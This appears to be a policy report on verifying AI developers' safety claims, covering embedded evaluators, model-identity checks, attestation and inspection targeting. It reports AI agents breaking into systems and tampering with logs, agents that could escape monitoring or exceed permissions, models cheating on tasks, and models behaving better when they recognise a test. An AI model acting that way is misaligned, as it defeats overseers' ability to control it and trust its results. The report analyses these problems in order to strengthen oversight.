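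The report's gaps seem to come mainly from its scope and the time available rather than from redactions. According to the report's opening, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

The visit was too short to meet even AAL-1, but the researchers saw internal records that AAL-1 auditors would not normally get. They learned a lot about one week but little else about the company. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

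METR had already called for a more regular process, in which companies would log such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would ask what drove the misbehaviour and how the agents' training produced it. Ideally they would be independent, or independent researchers would at least review their work.

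### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and systems. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same level of access as employees. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

OpenAI had already tried a version of this. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses that could have let agents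 escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had also agreed not to reveal independently what OpenAI redacted, so readers couldn't tell how much was missing.

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before the assessors publish. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It matters more for a finding that OpenAI broke one of its own rules, because by the time the public reads about it, OpenAI can say that the problem no longer exists.

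On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms. Two of the assessors published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will do | Limits |
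|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), with a second assessment of monitoring planned | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
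| Transluce | Spends six weeks, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyses the internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of this amounts to what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In October, METR said evaluators should ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would fall short of its proposal. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators and is glad the work is happening at all, but he considers it a retreat from the September pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

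HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce, for instance, plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

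Some of the restrictions protect trade secrets, which AI companies worry evaluators could carry to rivals. Brundage and colleagues accept that deep access has to be secure, and suggest on-site work, monitored devices and confidentiality agreements with real penalties. They also describe secure computing environments in which neither side can see what the other needs to protect. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. These measures control what information leaves the company, but concern about leaks doesn't explain why OpenAI should choose which of its employees can talk to an evaluator who is already bound to secrecy.

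According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found a similar problem in another such prototype, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the unredacted report, but the ban on publishing results about internal-only models would stop it from telling the public. Apollo's work also covers unreleased models, so the public may learn something about them from Apollo's reports.

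The November terms do improve on the summer pilot in one way, by allowing more public disclosure. Apollo can explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will list the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI withheld the records of a failed test, readers would at least learn that it hadn't met a request for test records.

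Apollo's four months and its access to training data, monitoring records and staff are close to AAL-2. A thorough report from Apollo would be good evidence that outsiders can do this work. But AAL-2 auditors pick their own samples, and if OpenAI picks the models and the employees, Apollo can't be sure the sample is typical.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

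Korbak's account appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that his job was to talk to METR and that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had done so, without giving details or putting anything in writing. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

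OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information and that their misconduct went beyond sharing it with an outside organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three had written a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to let its staff talk to them openly, and that OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations.

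Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job is to answer an investigator's questions could easily go further than company policy allows, and a company could be quicker to punish this in someone who had criticised it. To judge between them, outsiders would need to know what information the three shared and what the policy said about it. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details, so he may not know this either.

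Whoever is right about the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Suppose an OpenAI employee has seen a worrying test result and wants to tell Apollo. If the employee isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A cautious employee might well say nothing. A written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would protect both sides, since employees would know what they were allowed to say and OpenAI could point to the rule if someone broke it.

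The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. METR was one of the four assessors in November, though on narrower terms than it wanted.

### One model, three measurements

Even with complete records and employees who talk freely, inspectors would still have to interpret test results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, and that a model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So an inspector can't correct for the problem by assuming that real behaviour is always a bit worse than the test suggests. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because models that did better in the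 tests also tended to do better in real use.

Scoring can make an even larger difference. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

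Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds without cheating in 30, fails in 40 and cheats in 30. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%. If the scorer excludes the cheating attempts, the rate is 30 out of 70, or 43%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60%. Only this last rate puts tasks of this length within the model's horizon.

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model has shown it can do properly, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out attempts where the model cheated assumes that they were otherwise like the rest, but a model may cheat mostly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success will often overstate the model's skill, but someone worried about hacking may care more that the model reached its goal than whether it followed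 the rules.

Suppose Larkfield's framework treats a model as dangerously autonomous if its time horizon exceeds 40 hours, and its new model gets the same three estimates as GPT-5.6 Sol. The model is below the threshold if cheating counts as failure, and far above it if cheating counts as success. An AAL-4 inspector could read every log and identify every case of cheating, but would still need to know which scoring method the framework requires. If the framework doesn't specify one, Larkfield can choose the method after seeing the results.

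## Whether the system inspected is the system in use

Suppose the inspectors settle on a scoring method and conclude that Larkfield's model passed. Their result applies to the model they tested, with the settings it had that day. Larkfield's customers may be using a different model, or the same model with different settings.

### Many models and changing settings

A developer rarely runs a single model. Brundage and colleagues list research models that never leave the company, early builds for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and copies that run in a customer's own data centre. They call it "portfolio blindness" when an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one.

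Larkfield's inspectors tested version 4.1, the model behind its public service. Larkfield has also trained a version on chemistry papers for a drug company, and its engineers use a prototype of version 5 without the misuse filter. Even if the inspectors' findings are accurate, they may not apply to the other two models, because the drug company's version may know more chemistry and the prototype may be more capable than either of the others. The Hugging Face break-in showed that an unreleased prototype can do harm.

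A service's behaviour can also change while the model's weights stay the same, because it depends on the system prompt (instructions that the developer adds to every conversation), the filters, the tools the model can use, and the rules for choosing which model answers each request. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for when changes like these leave an audit's results out of date.

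Suppose the inspectors found on 3 March that Larkfield's filter blocked 95 of 100 forbidden requests. Over the next two months, Larkfield loosens the filter because biology teachers complain about refusals, lets the model search the web, and sends some requests to a smaller model at busy times. Each change has an ordinary commercial reason. The March finding was correct, but by May the filter blocks only 80 of the same 100 requests, and those that get through reach a model with web access.

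The developer may not know about the change either. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. The bug stopped the model from choosing the most likely next words, so the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in its answers to English questions.

### Ways to tie a finding to a deployment

A verifier has four main ways to check whether a finding still applies to the system in use.

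| Method | What goes in | What it can show | What must be trusted | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fingerprint of the weights** | The model's file | The file is identical to the one inspected | Whoever computes the fingerprint on the live system | Standard technique |
| **Comparison of outputs** | Answers from the live service and from a reference copy | The answers probably do, or don't, come from the inspected model | The reference copy, and the range of variation treated as normal | Research tools |
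| **Hardware attestation** | The chip's signed measurement of the software it loaded | A particular machine started with the inspected software | The chip's maker, and the physical security of the machine | Chips on sale, but little used for AI services |
| **Logs and monitoring** | Records of versions, settings and filter decisions | What changed, and when | That the records are complete and unaltered | Common inside companies, rare for outsiders |

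The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single number among the billions in a model's weights produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the inspectors put the hash of version 4.1 in their certificate, anyone who has a model file can check whether it is the file the inspectors tested.

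Customers don't have that access, so someone must compute the hash on the machines that serve them. If Larkfield does this itself and announces the result, it has only made another declaration. A different hash also doesn't show whether someone made a harmless correction or a dangerous change, since either alters the hash completely. The hash covers only the files used to compute it, so Larkfield could change the filter or the system prompt without affecting the hash of the weights.

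### Identifying a model from its answers

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that customers and outside auditors usually see only a fixed interface. They have to infer from the answers which model produced them.

Most research on this concerns companies that host or resell other developers' models, because they can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and tested three of them closely. Of the 24 models on offer, 11 gave answers that matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three differed noticeably from the official version. On medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right, while the resold versions averaged about 37%.

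The safety results differed too. On one jailbreak test, the official Gemini model scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions scored about 0.67. Anyone who tested only a resold version would have underestimated how easily people could misuse the official one. These results are not evidence about whether developers substitute models in their own services, but they show that findings from one service can be misleading about another that offers a model under the same name.

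Zhang and colleagues also tested their methods on six services whose true models they knew. Fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to a set of questions with those of known models, wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. A statistical test of whether two sets of answers came from the same model wrongly flagged honest services 4.67% of the time and missed substitutes 18.67% of the time.

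If substitution were rare, many of the flags from even the better method, fingerprinting, would be wrong. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 services use the wrong model. Fingerprinting would catch about 48 of them but also flag about 29 honest services, so more than a third of the flagged services would be honest. A flag is therefore a good reason to inspect the server, but a weak basis for a penalty.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Companies often save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with less precision. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to distinguish quantized models from the originals. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than chance. Comparing the probabilities a model gives each word works better, but many services don't reveal them.

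*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test for a verifier who has a copy of the claimed model. The verifier collects, say, 200 answers from the service and has its own copy calculate how surprising each word is. Each answer then gets a score:

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ √(variance of the surprise)

An answer that the claimed model wrote should usually score near zero. The verifier corrects for the service's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, and counts the answers that still score above 3. If scores followed a bell curve, only about one in 740 answers from the claimed model would score that high. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the verifier also runs its own copy of the model under many ordinary settings. It flags the service only if the service's count is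 higher than the claimed model would normally produce under any of those settings.

The test flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. It was worst at detecting the previous release of the same model. Under ordinary user settings, it detected that release 69% of the time when one company hosted it, but never when the developer did. This is a problem for an inspector because Larkfield is much more likely to move its customers from version 4.1 to 4.2 than to a rival's model.

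*API-TAIL* also treats a changed system prompt as normal variation, since honest companies use different ones. That makes sense for a customer checking whether they got the model they paid for. But a new system prompt can change what a model will help with, so an inspector could get a clean result from this test even after a change that matters for safety.

A verifier can do much better if the developer cooperates. In a method by Karvonen and colleagues, the developer shares the random seed, the number that determines the service's "random" choices. The verifier then processes the same text with a trusted copy of the model and checks whether it would have chosen the same words. Normally more than 98% match. Repeating a request and comparing the answers isn't enough to verify the model, because tiny rounding differences can change the answer even when the model is set to always pick the most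 likely word. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study that ran the same request 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different answers.

This method could distinguish a heavily quantized model from the original almost perfectly using 300 tokens (words or parts of words). It was less sensitive when the verifier and the company used different chips, and for one model it then had trouble detecting a slight increase in temperature. Larkfield would have to provide its seeds and a copy of the model, but the verifier could do the work on Larkfield's premises without taking the weights away.

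### What a chip can attest

Some chips can run a program in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operator can't read or alter through other software. When the program starts, the chip measures what it has loaded and signs the measurement with a secret key. An outsider can check the signature with the chipmaker's public key and compare the measurement with that of the inspected software.

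*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to connect an audit to the answers customers later receive. The auditor encrypts its test questions and the developer encrypts its model before sending them into the sealed area, so neither sees the other's secrets. The machine runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the questions and the test software. The statement goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the service, the chip signs another statement that the answer came from a model with the same hash. Larkfield's customers could then confirm that they were using the model with the published biology score, and the check would fail if Larkfield deployed the wrong version by accident.

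The prototype ran a small quantized model on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the unquantized model on a graphics chip without the protection. Newer chips have removed most of that difference. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that the protection slowed a well-configured service by only about 1–3% on up to eight chips in one machine. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and did not measure the links between machines or test whether the protection could withstand an attack. But Cai and colleagues also found a slowdown of under 3% on a busy server with an earlier chip.

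Cost therefore no longer seems to be the main obstacle. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the services of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none offered this kind of attestation to customers who use its models through an API. Ansari thinks the companies could provide it within two or three years and blames their product decisions for the delay. None of the four signs model evaluation results either.

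Attestation shifts trust from the developer to the chipmaker, and its reliability also depends on who has physical access to the machine. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, trusted execution environments are designed to resist software attacks and are not inherently secure against someone with physical access. Schnabl and colleagues are more optimistic because the chips encrypt their memory. Physical access matters more for AI developers than for most users of the technology, since a developer that runs its own data centre can get to the hardware.

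*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that nobody can make such hardware completely tamper-proof, so it should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace. International nuclear inspectors take a similar approach. But someone then has to visit the data centre to look for traces.

Even perfect attestation would cover only the machines that use it. A customer who expects a signature with every answer will notice if one is missing, but Larkfield's engineers, who use the version 5 prototype inside the company, have no reason to ask for one. Portfolio blindness would therefore remain a problem for internal systems.

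A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need to trust the chip. It lets a company prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. But with one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite, preparing and proving a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take about 41 days. Ansari places this method among those that typically need another five to ten years of research.

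### Certificates that lapse when the system changes

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Larkfield's March certificate could apply only while the model's hash stays the same, the filter stays at least as strict and the model has no web access. Software could check these conditions every hour, so the certificate would have lapsed the day Larkfield loosened the filter.

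Auditors would also time their checks to how quickly things change. They would review a company's management and safety culture periodically, look again after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for filters and settings.

It is hard to decide which changes should cancel the certificate. If every change does, a company that updates its service each week will almost never have a valid one. If only important changes do, someone has to decide which ones are important, and Larkfield will know about them first.

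After each update, the verifier could run a short automatic retest that sends 100 forbidden requests and raises an alarm if 12 or more get through. If the filter still blocks 95% on average, the retest will raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time. If it now blocks only 80%, the retest will catch the change about 99% of the time. The verifier would need fresh requests of similar difficulty for each retest, or Larkfield might end up with a filter that works mainly on the old ones.

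Monitoring also depends on complete, unaltered records. Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning, according to Ansari, but this mainly lets their own systems confirm that nobody has altered it. Copying log entries to the verifier as they are written would prevent anyone from editing them later, including AI agents like those that tried to tamper with logs during the Hugging Face attack. But it wouldn't reveal events that were never logged.

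### Volkswagen's emissions software

All of this can establish that the inspected software is the software in use, but that may not be enough, because the same software can behave differently during an inspection. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests.

Volkswagen fitted about 11 million cars worldwide with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls in full during the test but reduced them in normal driving. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which made the case public in September 2015, said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

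The laboratory measurements were accurate, but the car would rarely run that way for its owner. Comparing the test car's software with that of a customer's car wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the two programs could be identical. A signed statement from a trusted chip would have confirmed that they matched.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on roads in California. In results published in 2014, the two Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit many times over, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting what it had done. The European Union later added road tests to its approval process for new cars.

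An AI developer could deliberately do something similar. To detect this, a verifier would need to measure the same behaviour in a formal test and in ordinary use, and make the developer explain any large difference. A gap wouldn't prove cheating, since real users ask different questions from testers, just as hills and cold weather affect a car's emissions. The BMW was useful because it showed that a diesel car could do much better on the same roads.

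### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, perhaps because test scenarios often look artificial. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. They also found that models acted deceptively less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, which is evidence that such reasoning affected their behaviour.

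If a model gets better at recognising tests, its test results can be distorted even if its behaviour in real use never changes. Suppose Larkfield's model gives dangerous help in 10% of risky situations when it thinks they are real, but in only 1% when it thinks they are tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, inspectors will measure a failure rate of 8.2%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, they will measure 1.9%. Larkfield could honestly announce that failures had fallen by three quarters, although customers would still face a 10% failure rate.

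Leaving out the tests that the model recognised doesn't fully solve this. The model may recognise the most extreme requests most easily, in which case the remaining tests would be unusually mild. Inspectors also can't be sure which tests it recognised. They can count the times it wrote that it was being tested, but Ansari notes that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer.

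Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests when researchers suppressed the internal signals it used to recognise that it was being tested. This suggests that the ordinary test results had been too favourable. Suppressing those signals requires white-box access, which most outside evaluators don't get.

In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo had found no glaring misalignment in early testing but gave no formal assessment. The model so often said it was being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. This was more useful than a pass, because readers learned that the available tests weren't enough to judge the model's alignment.

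The distortion can also make a model look less safe than it is. Some of OpenAI's models, for example, followed warnings more in real use than in tests. A model might break a rule in a test because it treats the situation as a game with no consequences. Inspectors therefore need data from real use to learn even the direction of the error.

### Unannounced checks and real conversations

Unannounced inspections are most useful against a company that prepares for inspections. Suppose Larkfield's filter is off for some customers on 5% of days. An annual inspection on an announced date would probably miss this, and would certainly miss it if Larkfield checked the filter the day before. Monthly checks on random days would have about a 46% chance of finding it within a year, and weekly checks about 93%.

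Some of these checks cost little. A verifier can open ordinary customer accounts and have software send forbidden requests at random times. Larkfield might suspend such accounts for misuse, so the verifier would need permission in advance. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal "safe harbors" to protect good-faith auditors who follow good practice. Unannounced testing also leaves the verifier's questions in Larkfield's records, and Larkfield might later train on them, even by accident.

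Ordinary accounts don't give access to internal systems, so inspectors would need standing permission to enter Larkfield's offices or networks to check the version 5 prototype without notice. A thief could exploit the same permission, and Brundage and colleagues cite two leading AI companies that have already had research secrets stolen. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the date and the choice of system secret but agree in advance on who the inspectors are, which devices they use and how staff will supervise them.

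None of this prevents a model from recognising a test, because a request that surprises everyone at Larkfield can still look artificial. A sample of what the model did for real users is better evidence for that problem. It also includes the settings, tools and filters in use at the time, so it can reveal configuration drift.

Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and employers' secrets, and they didn't agree to let an inspector read about them. Ansari points out that this monitoring affects privacy far more directly than monitoring how a company trains its models, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. Larkfield could remove names before inspectors saw anything, but the details of a conversation often identify the person anyway.

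Trusted execution environments could help here too, by letting the verifier's software search conversations inside a sealed area and release only totals, or a few cases for a person to examine. This would limit how much anyone read, but the software would make mistakes. To find out how many, the verifier would need to read some of the conversations the software had dismissed.

Random sampling works well for common problems but often misses rare ones. If one conversation in 100,000 contains serious help with a weapon, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of including at least one. The verifier would need to sample about 300,000 to have a 95% chance. Searching only the conversations that Larkfield's filter flagged would be much faster and would invade fewer people's privacy, but the verifier would never see the dangerous conversations that the filter missed.

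## Choosing which deployments to inspect from compliance history

Testing filters, reading logs and visiting offices all take time, and inspectors can't do them for every deployment. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has the same problem on a much larger scale. It covers about 8 million workplaces and, even with help from state agencies, has the resources to visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). AI inspectors would have far fewer systems to cover, but a single audit can take weeks. They could choose deployments partly by compliance history, the record of past inspections, failures, incidents and corrections, as ports do when they choose which ships to inspect.

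### How much a ranking helps

Suppose Larkfield runs 40 deployments, two of them break the rules, and inspectors have time to examine five. If they choose at random, the chance that they miss the first bad deployment is 35/40, and the chance that they then miss the second as well is 34/39. Multiplying the two gives 76%, so they have a 24% chance of finding at least one. In general, the chance is

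*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where *N* is the number of deployments, *k* the number that break the rules, *n* the number inspected, and C(*a*, *b*) the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

Suppose the inspectors rank the deployments by compliance history, both bad ones are in the top ten, and they choose their five at random from those ten. The chance of finding at least one bad deployment rises to 1 − (5/10 × 4/9), or 78%. Without the ranking, they would have to inspect 21 deployments to do as well.

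The gain depends entirely on the ranking. If only one of the bad deployments is in the top ten, the chance is 50%, and if neither is, it is zero. A ranking unrelated to compliance would average 24%, the same as choosing at random. A ranking can do worse than random if Larkfield knows how it works and puts its riskiest work in deployments that score low.

These figures also assume that an inspection always finds the problem. Heyes (1994) notes that an inspector may miss a violation, or find it but not collect enough evidence for a penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) allows for missed violations and for repeated rounds of inspection. If each inspection catches a problem with probability *d*, the chance of catching one particular bad deployment within *c* rounds is

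1 − (1 − *dn*/*N*)ᶜ

If inspectors choose five of 40 deployments at random each month, and an inspection has a 0.8 chance (*d*) of detecting a violation, they have a 10% chance of catching a single noncompliant deployment each month and a 72% chance over a year. If that deployment is among the ten ranked highest for risk based on compliance history, and inspectors choose five at random from those ten, they have a 40% chance each month and a 78% chance over three months.

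*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the quality of each check matters more than the frequency of checks. The formula supports this only slightly. If *d* were 0.4, a year of monthly rounds would catch the deployment 46% of the time. Doubling *d* would raise that to 72%, and doubling the number of rounds would raise it to 71%. A better argument for improving the checks is that more rounds won't help if the inspectors' requests can't reveal a weakness in Larkfield's filter. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that each round is an independent chance to catch the deployment.

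### Why firms comply when inspections are rare

Inspections can also change what firms do before an inspector arrives. In the simplest model, a firm complies if complying costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the fine and any other losses. But compliance with US pollution rules was generally thought to be high, even though inspections were infrequent and fines were small or absent. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in which a regulator sorts firms into two groups by their compliance record, inspects the group with the worse record much more often, and lets firms leave that group by complying.

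*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) sets out the model and the conditions under which firms comply. Suppose complying costs a firm 10 per period and the fine for cheating is 12. The discount factor is 0.9, so a cost of 10 in the next period matters as much to the firm as a cost of 9 now.

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of inspection in each period** | 0.1 | 0.5 |
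| **Expected fine for cheating** | 1.2 | 6 |
| **If an inspector finds compliance** | The firm stays | The firm returns to the lenient group |
| **If an inspector finds cheating** | The firm moves to the strict group | The firm stays |
| **The firm's cheapest choice** | Cheat | Comply |

In the strict group, a firm that cheats pays an expected fine of 6 instead of 10 for compliance, so cheating looks cheaper. But it also gives up the chance to return to the lenient group, where it can cheat at an expected cost of only 1.2. Once the firm takes this into account, it complies in the strict group as long as the cost is no more than

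*p*₂*F* + *δp*₂(*p*₂*F* − *p*₁*F*) ÷ (1 − *δ*(1 − *p*₁))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the inspection rates in the lenient and strict groups, *F* is the fine and *δ* is the discount factor. The first term is the expected fine, 6. The second is the value of a chance to leave the strict group, 11.4. The total is 17.4, which exceeds the compliance cost of 10, so the firm complies.

In the lenient group the firm cheats, because 1.2 is much less than 10. The threat of being moved to the strict group doesn't change this, because a firm that always complied would pay 10 per period in either group and so would have no reason to fear the move.

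Firms therefore cycle between the groups. In each period, inspectors catch a tenth of the firms in the lenient group and release half of those in the strict group. These flows balance when one sixth of the firms are in the strict group, so one sixth comply at any time. The average inspection rate is also one sixth. If the regulator inspected every firm at that rate, the expected fine would be 2 and nobody would comply.

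This is a gain from the same number of inspections, but five sixths of the firms still cheat. Friesen points out that targeting has no advantage if the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time. The expected fine in the lenient group would then have to exceed 10, which would take an inspection rate of 83% or a fine of more than 100. Friesen suggests that regulators might aim for full compliance for toxic substances and accept less where violations do less harm. In AI, partial compliance with paperwork deadlines might likewise be tolerable, but a safeguard against biological weapons has to work in deployments with good records too.

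The model's results are more encouraging for capped fines, the problem Harrington set out to address. If inspectors checked the strict group in every period, firms in it would comply even if compliance cost them 63, more than five times the fine. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which may be much less than a safeguard costs a large developer. A strict group that developers badly want to leave could therefore add to the pressure on them to comply.

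Friesen also proposes a version that needs fewer inspections. The regulator moves firms into the strict group at random and never inspects the lenient group, but firms must still pass an inspection to leave the strict group. With the numbers above, the regulator could keep one sixth of firms compliant by inspecting about 5% of all firms per period. However, every firm in the lenient group would cheat without risk of being caught, and the scheme can't achieve high rates of compliance.

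### Whether firms behave like this

The strict group works only if firms care enough about the future. In the worked case, firms in the strict group stop complying if the discount factor falls below about 0.67. A developer that thinks it must release a model this month or lose the market to a rival may well be that impatient. Scholz reaches a similar conclusion with a different model in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*. In that model, regulators who both punish and forgive get cooperation only from firms that care enough about later encounters.

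Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's model on 114 students, who were paid according to their choices. In one condition, compliance cost 200 and the expected fine in the strict group was 150. Students in the strict group complied 63% of the time when passing an inspection gave them a 90% chance of release, and 51% of the time when it gave them a 10% chance. The model predicted 100% and 0%. In the lenient group, students cheated at least 86% of the time in both cases, close to the model's prediction that they would always cheat.

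The students responded to the incentives in the expected direction, but much less sharply than the model implies. Cason and Gangadharan explain this by assuming that people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes cost more. A developer with lawyers and a compliance department might calculate more carefully than a student playing for about $13, though it also has a reputation to protect.

Evidence from real firms is more limited, because regulators seldom know what uninspected firms are doing. Cason and Gangadharan cite Helland's finding that American paper mills caught breaking the rules faced more frequent inspections for the next three to six months. They also cite Eckert's finding that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly. Both results fit Harrington's model but don't rule out other explanations. *Regulatory Dealing* proposes one,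 in which a regulator tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. A developer with 40 deployments would have many opportunities for such a bargain, and outsiders might mistake the regulator's tolerance for a clean record.

### What an AI compliance history would contain

Nobody keeps a compliance history for AI developers comparable to the shipping database. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that would show each company's safety policies, the regulations that apply to it, its lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. To choose inspections, a verifier would need more detail, including results for individual deployments:

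| Entry | What to record | How to use it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier findings** | Date, scope, depth and result of every inspection, including passes | Compare failure rates across similar inspections, and give old results less weight | Deeper inspections find more |
| **Late or missing reports** | Due dates, delivery dates, and refusals of access | Raise the priority of deployments with unexplained gaps | A small company may be disorganised but safe |
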